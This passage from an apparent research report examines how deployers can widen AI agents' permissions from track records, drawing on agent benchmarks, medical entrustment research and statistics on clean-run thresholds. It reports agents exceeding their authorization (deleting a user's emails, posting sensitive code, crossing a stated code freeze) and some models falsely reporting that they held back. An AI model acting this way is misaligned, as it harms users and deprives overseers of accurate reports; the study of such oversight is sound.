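Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its tendency to ask the user before continuing. Asking first doesn't seem to have reduced the amount of work finished, although the OpenHands figures exclude a few runs that timed out.

The harness also affects which model oversteps least. In Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but in Codex CLI, Sonnet overstepped less than half as often. A deployer who chose between them using results from the harness they don't use would pick the model that oversteps more.

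OpenHands isn't a safe choice for every model, though. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, ran 10,000 tests on four harnesses and five models, and OpenHands with GLM-5 had the worst rate, at 57.2%. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation in rates, the model for 21%, and the particular pairing of the two for the other 23%. The follow-up concentrated on scenarios that had already tempted an agent, so its rates are higher than a deployer should expect and aren't comparable with those in the table.

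A track record therefore applies to a model in a particular harness. A company that had watched Sonnet 4.6 work in OpenHands might expect it to overstep in about one in 90 tasks like these. If the company moved the model to Claude Code with approvals off, it would overstep in more than one in four. The record should also include the approval settings, since a low overstep rate is little evidence of good judgment if the harness blocked the oversteps.

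### Beyond programming

Agents also overstep in other kinds of work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases and expands them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an "authorization contract" made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't cover. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

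Four models each ran in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs, and the agents acted beyond their authorization in 19.2% of them. The rates ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Of all the results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate and GLM 5.3 the highest, 16 points apart, both at high effort in the same harness, OpenAI's Agents SDK. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the same two models were nearly level, at 17.8% and 19.2%. Averaged over all the models, the three harnesses differed by less than two points, so harness averages would have hidden the difference that matters to someone choosing a model.

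Agents that finished more tasks were no more likely to stay in bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95% of their tasks, but GLM overstepped in 24% of its runs and GPT in 15%. This is evidence against the skeptic's prediction that an ordinary skill score will also reveal judgment, at least among models of similar skill. It is weak evidence about models of very different skill, because nearly all the configurations finished most of the tasks. In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), eight models doing security tests varied more in skill, and some models of similar skill again differed considerably in how well they stayed in scope.

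More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The average rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect varied slightly by model, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falling from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rising from 16.2% to 19.6%. A deployer therefore can't count on a higher effort setting to keep an agent within its task.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a shortcut that saves several steps or an old instruction that no longer applies, than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of the time when somebody had planted malicious text. Testing an agent only against attacks would therefore miss much of the overstepping.

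Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24% of the 720 combinations of agent and task, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had carried an independent 19% chance, the figure would have been about 47%. The oversteps must therefore be concentrated in certain combinations, where the same agent repeatedly oversteps on the same task. An agent with hundreds of clean runs on one kind of task may still overstep on another.

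### Agents that asked first

Agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and field of work.

This association doesn't prove that asking prevented the oversteps. An agent may be more likely to ask when a limit is easy to notice, and it would have stayed within such a limit anyway. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It was always available and refused every out-of-bounds proposal, whereas a busy employee might approve some without reading closely. To measure the effect of asking, researchers could give the same agents the same tasks and prevent them from asking in a random half of the runs.

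Timing further complicates the comparison, because in 68% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked its first question only after it had first overstepped.

### Who decides what the user implied

Instructions like "tidy up" leave most of their limits unsaid, so somebody has to decide what those limits are. In OverEager-Bench, the researchers decided in advance by choosing the traps. To check their rules, they had two people label 50 runs. One counted 15 as overeager and the other counted 19, while the rules had flagged 25.

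The two people agreed on 44 of the 50 runs. Some agreement would occur by chance, since both of them labeled most runs as acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.73. This is usually considered good, but it probably overstates how reliable the process is. Both people could see the rules' verdict before giving their own, and they saw only the first 200 characters of the prompt, which is little evidence of what a user meant.

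AuthorizationBench did better, with an AI judge and a human agreeing on 97 of 100 runs. But the judge had an easier task, because it only had to decide whether the agent had done something on a prepared list. The benchmark would miss any overstep that wasn't on the list.

One of the three disagreements shows how hard the open question can be. A user asked the AI agent to send their performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tier and a short memo. The human considered this an overstep because the user had asked only for dates. The judge treated the extra details as useful context because the list prohibited only sending the full records, which included items such as guest lists and access codes.

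A deployer has no prepared list for real work. The person who gave the instruction knows best what it meant, but a good or bad outcome may sway their judgment of whether the agent overstepped. The deployer could have two reviewers independently judge each sampled case from the full request and the log, before they learn the outcome. If they disagree, the fairest conclusion is usually that the instruction was unclear, and the deployer should rewrite it and leave the case out of the agent's record.

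### Whether harmless oversteps should count

Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which a user named Emily asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were all promotional. If the agent were being considered for wider permissions, should this count against it?

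The best reason to count it is that Emily was partly lucky. Suppose 1% of the messages an agent considers disposable are in fact important. If it deletes 20 of them without asking, it has an 82% chance of doing no damage. A company that counted only damage would probably give this agent a clean record, then let it manage an inbox of 10,000 messages.

AuthorizationBench supports this argument. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful cases and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, clearly overstepped less when it would cause harm. So a deployer shouldn't assume that an agent that oversteps in harmless ways will be more careful when it could do harm. Harmless oversteps, which made up 37% of all oversteps in the benchmark, can also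 alert a company to the problem before an agent causes harm.

Zhang and colleagues add a reason unrelated to prediction. Under the law of agency, people who act on someone else's behalf have a basic duty to stay within their assigned authority, whatever the outcome. Emily may also have to answer to her employer for what her agent does with the employer's email.

One argument against counting minor oversteps is that users often welcome them. Many people would be pleased if an agent that sent the performance dates also included the venues. If every such addition counted against it, the safest way for an agent to earn promotion would be to ask about each one, which would burden the company with questions. Training agents on such a record could also make them over-refuse more often. The count would be unreliable too, because reviewers are most likely to disagree about minor oversteps of unstated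 limits. A raw count would also give an extra venue name the same weight as a deleted database.

Counting these oversteps is still the better policy, as long as the company weighs each one by the harm it could reasonably have caused given what the agent knew, not by the harm that followed. Emily's agent would lose a lot of credit for deleting messages, because she had asked only for suggestions and a deleted message could have been important. It would lose less for archiving threads, which she can easily restore. The other agent would lose almost no credit for sending the venues. If a user says they like this kind of addition, the company can authorize it from then on, so it no longer counts as an overstep.

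An agent that crosses a clearly stated limit, as Replit's did during the code freeze, should lose credit even if nothing breaks. Reviewers don't have to guess what the user meant in such cases, and granting the agent wider permissions would mean relying on it to obey the limits that remain.

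## How medicine and other professions decide when to reduce supervision

Hospitals face a similar decision about residents, doctors who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty. A resident who works alone too early may harm a patient, but one who never works alone will not be ready to practice. Medical educators use the word entrustment for letting a trainee do a task with less supervision. A doctor who can do something in an exam may not do it on a night shift. Much of the research on entrustment comes from Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht. His early article *Trust, competence, and the supervisor's role in postgraduate training* (2006) pointed out that supervisors rely on much more than tests of competence when they trust a trainee with a critically ill patient.

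### One activity at a time

Supervisors entrust a resident with one activity at a time, such as caring for a healthy newborn. Ten Cate introduced the term entrustable professional activity (EPA) in 2005. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* defines an EPA as a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over completely once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised.

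Supervision of each activity falls in five stages. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Stage | The trainee | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Watches someone else do the work | Drafts decisions that nobody uses |
| 2. Direct supervision | Does the work with a supervisor in the room | Proposes each refund for an employee to approve |
| 3. Indirect supervision | Works with a supervisor available within minutes, who checks everything at first and less later | Pays refunds while an employee is on hand to answer questions and check them |
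| 4. No supervision | Works alone and reports the same day or the next | Pays refunds that an employee reviews the next day |
| 5. Supervise others | Oversees more junior trainees | Reviews other agents' refunds |

A resident can be at stage 4 for newborn care and stage 2 for a difficult procedure. A supervisor can let a resident do something once because the ward is busy, without setting a precedent. Standing permission normally comes from a program director or committee with evidence from several sources.

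*Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, from occupational therapy, lists the usual eight parts of a written EPA, including the limits of the activity, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence needed for the decision, and an expiration date. It then asks supervisors how they would assign a similar task to the same trainee next time. Answering requires them to judge future risk, while an ordinary grade describes past performance.

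The refund company could write its permissions the same way. One activity might be "refund lost parcels worth up to $50 when both delivery records agree". Handling parcels with conflicting records would be a separate activity, so doing well on the first would not reduce the agent's supervision on the second.

### What supervisors look for

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, studied how supervisors decide that a trainee is ready to work independently. They observed 88 members of hospital teaching teams for 216 hours and later used videos of clinical situations in 36 long interviews. Knowledge and skill was only one of four qualities that supervisors considered. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, combined the results of ten studies, including this one, and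 identified five qualities.

| Kennedy and colleagues | Ten Cate and Chen | In a trainee | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Capability | Does the task well in varied circumstances | Calculates and enters the refund correctly |
| Knowing one's limits | Humility | Asks for help when needed and accepts feedback | Escalates conflicting records |
| Truthfulness | Integrity | Admits errors and puts patients first | Reports which refund it did not pay |
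| Conscientiousness | Reliability | Follows through and behaves consistently | Checks both records every time |
| | Agency | Anticipates problems and takes the initiative | Points out that one depot loses many parcels |

These lists support the idea that skill alone shouldn't determine a permission, but they don't reduce skill to one of five equal factors. Ten Cate and Chen call capability the primary condition for entrustment, and more of the qualities in their studies fell under it than under any other heading. An honest, humble trainee who can't perform the procedure still needs a supervisor in the room.

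Agency is the hardest quality to transfer to AI. Ten Cate and Chen credit a trainee for noticing that something needs doing and acting on it, even outside the strict definition of the job. An AI agent that did this by correcting a delivery record would be taking an overeager action. They add that the trainee need not solve the problem personally, and this version suits an agent better. The refund agent can report the depot without permission to change anything there.

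Both lists also describe what supervisors value, which may differ from what keeps patients safe. Neither study tested whether the trainees supervisors trusted later did less harm. Researchers have to follow people into their careers to find out whether early conduct predicts anything.

### From medical school to the medical board

Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, worked backward from 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They compared these doctors with 469 graduates of the same schools, from about the same years, who had no disciplinary record. Half of these controls also worked in the same specialty as the disciplined doctor they were compared with.

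The people who collected the student files did not know which doctors had been in trouble. At least two researchers then rated any negative comments in each file for unprofessional behavior.

| In the medical school file | Disciplined doctors | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional behavior | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| Failed a course at first attempt, years 1–2 | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| Failed a course at first attempt, years 3–4 | 10.2% | 5.5% |
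| Three or more signs of irresponsibility | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Three or more signs of resisting improvement | 8.5% | 2.6% |

Irresponsibility included missing clinics and failing to follow up on patient care. Resisting improvement included arguing with criticism or not accepting it.

Papadakis and colleagues report the main result as an odds ratio. Among disciplined doctors, 92 had a record of unprofessional behavior and 143 did not, so the odds were 92/143, or 0.64. Among controls, the odds were 90/379, or 0.24. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 2.7. Adjusting for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses raised the ratio to 3.0, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 4.8. For repeated irresponsibility, the ratio was 8.5, but that figure depends on 20 disciplined doctors and four controls and has a plausible range of 1.8 to 40.

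The researchers estimate that unprofessional behavior accounted for 26% of the disciplinary action, failed courses in the first two years for 7%, and low admission scores for 1%. These estimates hold only if each factor contributed to the later discipline, which a study of old files can't establish. They also make failed courses look less predictive than they were. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for failing an early course was about 2.6, nearly the same as for unprofessional behavior, but fewer students failed a course, so failures could account for fewer of the cases.

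The study is therefore good evidence for considering conduct as well as skill, but not for ignoring skill. Its design favors conduct as a predictor in two ways. First, every doctor in it had graduated, so the weakest students were already gone. Second, it counted disciplinary actions by medical boards, which mostly punish misconduct. At least 74% of the violations involved unprofessional behavior, such as substance abuse or negligence, and only 6% were classed as incompetence. Grades might have been more predictive if the researchers had counted botched operations instead.

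The record is also weak evidence about any one person. Suppose boards eventually discipline 2% of graduates, or 200 out of 10,000. About 78 of those 200 will have a record of unprofessional behavior, as will about 1,880 of the other 9,800. A graduate with such a record then has a 4% chance of being disciplined, compared with 1.5% for a graduate without one. The higher risk justifies closer supervision, but 96% of graduates with a record will never be disciplined, and most of those who are disciplined will not have had one.

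Some authorities want to use this evidence anyway. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards require license applicants to report disciplinary action from medical school, so that the boards can more closely monitor doctors who were disciplined. Every American jurisdiction already examines the character and fitness of people who apply to become lawyers.

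*Dismissed Psychiatry Residents Who Appeal* (Godschalx and van Mook, 2023) examined the appeals of 19 Dutch psychiatry residents whose programs had dismissed them for unprofessional behavior between 2011 and 2020. Most had problems with their attitude, with keeping agreements or with learning from feedback. The last two closely resemble the behaviors that stood out in the American files.

### How far supervisors agree

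If supervisors disagree about what a resident should be allowed to do, the resident's permissions depend partly on who is on duty. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* breaks down the variation in scores for trainees learning to examine the stomach with a camera. The scores rate performance and aren't entrustment decisions, but such decisions use this kind of evidence. Differences in the trainees' ability explained only 31% of the variation. Another 8% came from some assessors being stricter than others, 18% from assessors' subjective views, and 43% from differences between cases.

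More observations help, but more assessors help more. If *a* assessors each watch a trainee *n* times, the standard formula is

reliability = 31 / (31 + 26/*a* + 43/(*a* × *n*))

where 26 is the sum of the two assessor effects. A single observation has a reliability of 0.31. Three assessors watching three times each reach 0.70, the threshold the researchers used. Two assessors watching 20 times each reach only 0.69, so nine observations by three people are worth slightly more than 40 by two. A lone assessor can never get past 31/57, or 0.54, however long they watch. Only 12% of the trainees had enough observations from enough people.

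The same arithmetic would apply to a refund company that asked one employee to review all of its agent's decisions, though the percentages may differ. If that employee is unusually lenient, having them read another thousand logs won't reveal it.

Asking directly about entrustment doesn't solve the problem. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* describes a five-point entrustment scale for residents who examine tissue samples during surgery. The average score was 4.72, and differences between residents explained 5% of the variation in scores. When nearly everyone gets top marks, supervisors can't use the scale to decide whom to promote.

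Supervisors also respond to things that have little to do with ability:

- **Confidence and fluency.** According to *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, physicians give more autonomy to residents who seem assertive and confident, and interpret a poor spoken presentation as poor clinical judgment. Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors relied on how trainees used language.
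- **Self-protection.** In *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, one supervisor explains their caution by saying "it is my name and my career at stake". Supervisors with more clinical experience were readier to trust.
- **Convenience.** *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* describes senior doctors who took over tasks from residents they considered strong, because they had time, wanted to speed up the ward or happened to be nearby.

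Fluency is a particular danger with AI agents, since a language model can write a confident, well-organized explanation of a bad decision. Anthropic's classifier avoids this danger by ignoring the agent's explanations. Convenience can also make a company's records misleading. An employee may take over a refund because it's easier, so a log of the takeover doesn't show that the agent was about to get it wrong.

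*Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* found that two-thirds of trainees' self-ratings were within one point of their supervisors' ratings on a nine-point scale, and that trainees rated themselves slightly lower on average. A deployer can't assume that an AI agent will also avoid overrating itself, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju often found models to be overconfident.

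### New hospital doctors and new drivers

Hospitals also supervise fully qualified doctors when they are new to the hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a focused review whenever a hospital first allows a doctor to perform a procedure there, even if the doctor is a surgeon with 20 years' experience elsewhere. Good credentials help the surgeon get permission to operate, but colleagues still check the first cases. A deployer could likewise consider a model's published scores when granting it a permission, and still check its first uses of that permission.

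Graduated driver licensing reduces supervision of teenagers in a similar way, but with far less judgment about the individual. A learner first drives with an adult in the car. In the middle stage, the teenager can drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, and a full license comes later.

| Practice | What the decision rests on | Who decides | What happens on failure |
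|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | Observed work on each activity, and conduct | Program director or committee | Closer supervision, more training or dismissal |
| Focused review | The first cases at the hospital, from records or direct observation | Leaders of the hospital's medical staff | A longer review, or limits on what the doctor may do |
| Graduated licensing | A road test, time served and often a clean driving record | State licensing agency, under fixed rules | Another test, a longer restricted stage or suspension |

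Graduated licensing has the best evidence on outcomes of the three, because states introduced it at different times and count every fatal crash. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared strong American programs with programs that had none of the main restrictions. Under the strong programs, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower among 16-year-old drivers but 12% higher among 18-year-olds.

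The cause of the increase is uncertain. Many states exempt new drivers aged 18 or over, so some teenagers may wait until then and skip the supervised stage. Others may reach 18 with less practice driving at night or with friends in the car. The decrease among 16-year-olds is also hard to interpret. The rates are per person, not per mile, so some of those teenagers may have been safer only because they drove less.

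Graduated licensing shows that limiting new drivers' exposure to dangerous situations can reduce harm while the restrictions last, even if nobody measures each driver's judgment. It doesn't show that drivers who complete the stages have better judgment afterward. A company could similarly start its refund agent on small refunds during office hours, when an employee can answer questions. It should then watch the agent most closely just after lifting a restriction, since a clean record on small daytime refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones at night.

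### A career, a license and a thousand copies

All these practices apply to people who have something to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that this is why companies can give employees so much authority. An employee may be able and permitted to do something, yet hold back because it would be improper or could end their career. Professional duties, supervision, pay and the threat of legal action influence employees' behavior alongside the formal rules.

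Some of these controls have software equivalents. A company that requires two employees to approve a payment can require an independent check on an agent's payment, and it can turn a written procedure into a rule in the harness. But Shajari sees no simple equivalent for professional responsibility or fear of losing one's reputation. Switching off an agent after an offense prevents another, but it doesn't deter the first one in the way that the threat of dismissal can deter a doctor.

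People and AI agents do face different incentives, but it is easy to exaggerate how much incentives improve people's conduct. The risk of losing their licenses did not stop the 235 disciplined doctors in the Papadakis study from misbehaving. Incentives can also make conduct worse. Ten Cate and Chen note that many trainees avoid asking for help because they feel ashamed or don't want to burden their supervisor. An AI agent has no career reason to hide a mistake, but it may still act and then falsely report that it held back, as some models did in AgentAbstain.

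A surgeon who meets a new temptation still risks losing their license, which is a reason to expect good conduct even in situations nobody has tested. The deployer of an AI agent lacks that reason. The deployer has only the agent's past behavior and the limits in the harness, and so has to rely more on those limits.

Another difference is that agents can be copied. A company might employ 1,000 clerks, each with their own blind spots, or run 1,000 copies of one agent that all share the same ones. Suppose a fraudster's story has a 1% chance of fooling any given clerk into paying $50. If the fraudster tries it on all 1,000, about ten will pay and the company will lose about $500. Now suppose the story has a 1% chance of fooling the agent, and all the copies react alike. The average loss is still $500, but the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $50,000. A fraudster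 can also keep trying new stories on one copy until one works, then use it on the rest.

Promoting the wrong resident leaves a hospital with one doctor working beyond their ability, but an AI agent may run as 1,000 copies. A company therefore has good reason to widen an agent's permissions for a few copies first.

An agent can also change much faster than a doctor. Shajari argues that an earlier permission may no longer be justified after a change to the agent's model, instructions, tools, memory or harness, and proposes a system that ties permissions to current evidence. The change may be for the worse even when the new model is more capable. In AgentAbstain, for example, GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5 at abstaining. A company that switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would have had a different agent under a similar name, and the old track record would no longer have applied.

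Finally, hospitals accept some risk because residents learn from responsibility. Handling a case alone may make a borderline resident a better doctor. An AI agent doesn't improve this way unless its developer retrains it or it keeps useful notes. A deployer therefore gains less from leaving a borderline agent unsupervised, and should usually demand stronger evidence than a hospital would before reducing supervision.

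### Logs and repeated cases

A deployer can have stronger evidence about an agent than a hospital has about a resident, because it can watch the agent far more closely. A supervisor sees a small part of a resident's work and hears about much of the rest from the resident, whereas a harness can record every tool call an agent makes. A reviewer may not be able to tell from the log why the agent acted, but can check what it did without relying on the agent's own account.

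A deployer can also give an agent the same case many times. A hospital cannot do this with a resident, who would recognize the patient, and differences between cases were the largest source of variation in the gastroscopy scores. The refund company can reset its test system and present the same conflicting delivery records repeatedly, or change only the refund amount to see whether the agent becomes more careful.

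Repetition reveals errors that a single observation would probably miss. If an agent mishandles the conflicting records once in 20 attempts, an employee who sees one attempt has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one error is over 99%.

A company learns little about other cases by repeating one, however, because an agent's errors may be concentrated in particular tasks, as the oversteps in AuthorizationBench were. With 1,000 test runs, the company would therefore usually learn more from 200 different refund requests, run five times each, than from one request run 1,000 times.

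## How much good conduct justifies a wider permission

However a company divides up its test runs, it still has to decide how many successes are enough to widen a permission. Some proposals leave the number open. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help run scientific computing jobs and a person must approve each job they submit. Its developers would drop that approval for a kind of action only after evidence that the agent can carry it out reliably without human correction. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages of autonomy, and an agent advances on the basis of "demonstrated reliability, alignment, and operational safety".

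### Promotion by correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) comes closer to a usable rule. Its agent learns a professional's way of working and has a separate stage for each kind of work.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watches and produces nothing | Works as usual |
| L0 Sandbox | Writes drafts | Reviews every draft |
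| L1 Draft | Prepares actions | Approves each one before it has an outside effect |
| L2 Autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

The main measure is the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja calculate it over blocks of consecutive outputs. An agent can leave the first stage once a person authorizes it. For each later promotion:

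1. The correction rate must be lower than it was three blocks earlier.
2. The rate must also be at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the company has a validated automatic quality scorer, enough of the outputs in the block must score well.
4. A person must approve the promotion. Demotion, by contrast, can be automatic.

Suppose the refund company uses blocks of 50 refunds and a threshold of 2%. An agent that needs six corrections in the first block, then four, two and one, meets the first two conditions, because its correction rate has fallen from 12% to 2%. An agent that needs no corrections in any of the four blocks is better but cannot be promoted, because its rate has not fallen.

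Whether a good agent meets the first condition also depends partly on chance. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 2% has about a 35% chance of doing better in one block of 50 than in an earlier one. Improvement may be encouraging in a trainee, but a deployer needs to know how often the agent is wrong now. Requiring a low rate that isn't clearly rising would be enough.

A correction rate also counts rewording a sentence the same as correcting a wrong payee. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends recording what the reviewer changed, because correcting punctuation has very different implications from correcting the target of an action.

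Weber and Taneja's pilot compared ways of producing good answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition. Another AI model scored the answers, and the average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 once the agent had guidance drawn from the professional's methods. No agent moved up a stage, so the pilot did not test the promotion rule and provides no evidence that agents promoted under it go on to behave well.

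### What 300 clean refunds show

Suppose employees check 300 of the agent's refunds and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clean record is therefore good evidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. More generally, the highest error rate *e* that *n* clean cases leave open, at 95% confidence, is the solution to

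(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 refunds, that gives 3/300, or 1%. If the employees had found one error, the limit would be about 1.6%. The agent may well be better than this, but the record can't show it.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber use the same formula to criticize the rule of thumb that an agent can act alone after ten clean approvals, since an agent with that record could still fail as much as 25.9% of the time. They propose requiring 29 clean approvals for low-risk work such as editing documents, 59 for ordinary computer commands and 149 for changes to important program code. They acknowledge that their own software still uses ten by default.

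A rule that allows no errors will also reject many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 refunds without a mistake. The company can allow a few errors if it checks more cases. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent will pass if its error rate is a fifth of the limit.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show at least 95% right | Cases needed to show at least 99% right | Chance that the good agent passes |
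|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

The company should choose a row before it looks at the results. In Taneja and Weber's system, any rejection sets the count back to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 approvals, on average, to reach 59 in a row. They treat the long wait as a drawback of the rule, but allowing restarts is also a weakness, because an agent that can keep trying will eventually succeed. Even an agent with a 10% failure rate would get 59 in a row after about 5,000 refunds on average, or four months at 40 a day.

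Some actions are so dangerous that no realistic record of good conduct could justify letting an agent take them unattended. A company that could accept only one failure in 100,000 would need about 300,000 cases without a failure, which would take 20 years at 40 a day. Jarmak concludes that a person should always approve such actions. Taneja and Weber likewise never let an agent earn permission to perform 13 of their 33 kinds of action unattended, including reading credentials and deleting a code repository.

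### Planting tests of judgment

Most refunds test only skill. If 2% of requests call for escalation, the 300 refunds contain about six tests of whether the agent knows when to ask. If it handles all six correctly, we can be 95% confident only that it gets at least about 61% of such cases right, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. If it mishandles one of the six, that figure drops to 42%.

Showing that the agent gets at least 95% right takes 59 correct decisions in a row. The company would have to wait for about 2,950 requests to collect that many, or 74 days at 40 a day. An overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem sooner, because an agent that never escalated would still be 99% accurate if it settled every ordinary request correctly and guessed right on half of the others.

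Deployers should therefore plant test cases. The refund company can run 59 tests of judgment in a day by putting pairs of original and altered requests through its test system. It should score the original and altered requests separately, because cases that need escalation are much more common in the test than in real work.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and alike. Independence fails if the company makes 60 cases by taking 12 requests and writing five versions of each, because an agent that understands one version will probably understand the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

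1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of versions and *r* is the correlation between results on versions of the same request. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 60 cases are worth only 20. A perfect score would then show that the agent gets at least 86% right, instead of 95%.

"Alike" means that the tests resemble the work the agent will do. Sixty cases with conflicting delivery records provide little evidence of how it will handle a forged receipt. The agent's real refunds also differ from the work it would do unsupervised, because it knew that an employee would approve or reject each one. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record measures how often things go wrong with a reviewer present, while the company needs to know what will happen without one. The record is even less reliable if reviewers are careless. If employees notice only half of the errors, the true error rate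 could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean refunds.

### From an error rate to a spending limit

Suppose the company can accept an average of $300 a month in wrongly paid refunds. If at most 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and every refund is for $50, the agent can pay out

$300 / 0.01 = $30,000 a month

or $1,000 a day, which is 20 refunds. If the record had included one error, the limit would be 1.6% and the agent could pay out only $625 a day. Better evidence therefore earns the agent a larger budget.

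This keeps the average loss down, but it doesn't rule out failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

The calculation also fails if a fraudster finds a story that the agent always believes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for using a track record to help judge whether an agent will misuse its authority, and a separate fixed ceiling to limit the damage if the record is misleading. Suppose the company could afford to lose $1,000 before an employee reviews the payments the next day. Three thousand clean refunds would support a budget of $10,000 a day by the first calculation, but the ceiling would stay at $1,000. The company could raise the ceiling by reviewing payments more often, but not by accumulating more clean refunds.

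A record on $50 refunds doesn't establish how the agent will handle $500 ones. Larger refunds involve different products and attract more determined fraudsters. The agent also needs to be surer before it pays a larger refund without asking. If a wrong refund costs the amount paid and a question costs $10, the agent should ask about a $50 refund when it is less than 80% sure, and about a $500 refund when it is less than 98% sure. An agent that goes ahead when it is 90% sure is therefore behaving well on $50 refunds, but it should ask at that level of confidence when the refund is $500.

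The company also needs more evidence for large refunds. Twenty $500 refunds a day total $300,000 a month, so keeping the average loss to $300 a month requires an error rate of no more than 0.1%. Showing that takes about 3,000 clean refunds of that size. Shajari suggests raising the value limit in stages. The company could move from $50 to $100 and then to $200, building a new record at each step.

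### What other designs count as evidence

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a hypothetical market in which agents hire one another. An agent's reputation is its verifiable history, and whoever hires it sets a threshold for how good that history must be. An agent above the threshold could get standing permission for routine, reversible tasks, while less trusted agents would face spending caps and mandatory oversight. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, and would sometimes need a person's approval.

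Most of this evidence is about reliability, such as whether the agent finished on time and how good its work was. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest scoring how clearly an agent reasons and whether it follows safety rules, which is closer to judgment. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A refund agent that escalates every difficult request might be inflating its reputation or showing good judgment. The company could tell which from its check for needless escalations.

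**Staged trust levels.** *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, defines four levels named after jobs. The alliance announced in April that it had acquired the framework, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). In June, the alliance described how to build the levels into its wider governance scheme in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

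| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum record at the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | None |
| Junior | Recommend actions for approval | 2 weeks |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people | 4 weeks, over 95% accuracy |
| Principal | Act alone within its field | 8 weeks, over 99% accuracy |

Promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value, no critical incidents and human sign-off. The framework lists refunds "within limits" as an example of work for a Senior agent.

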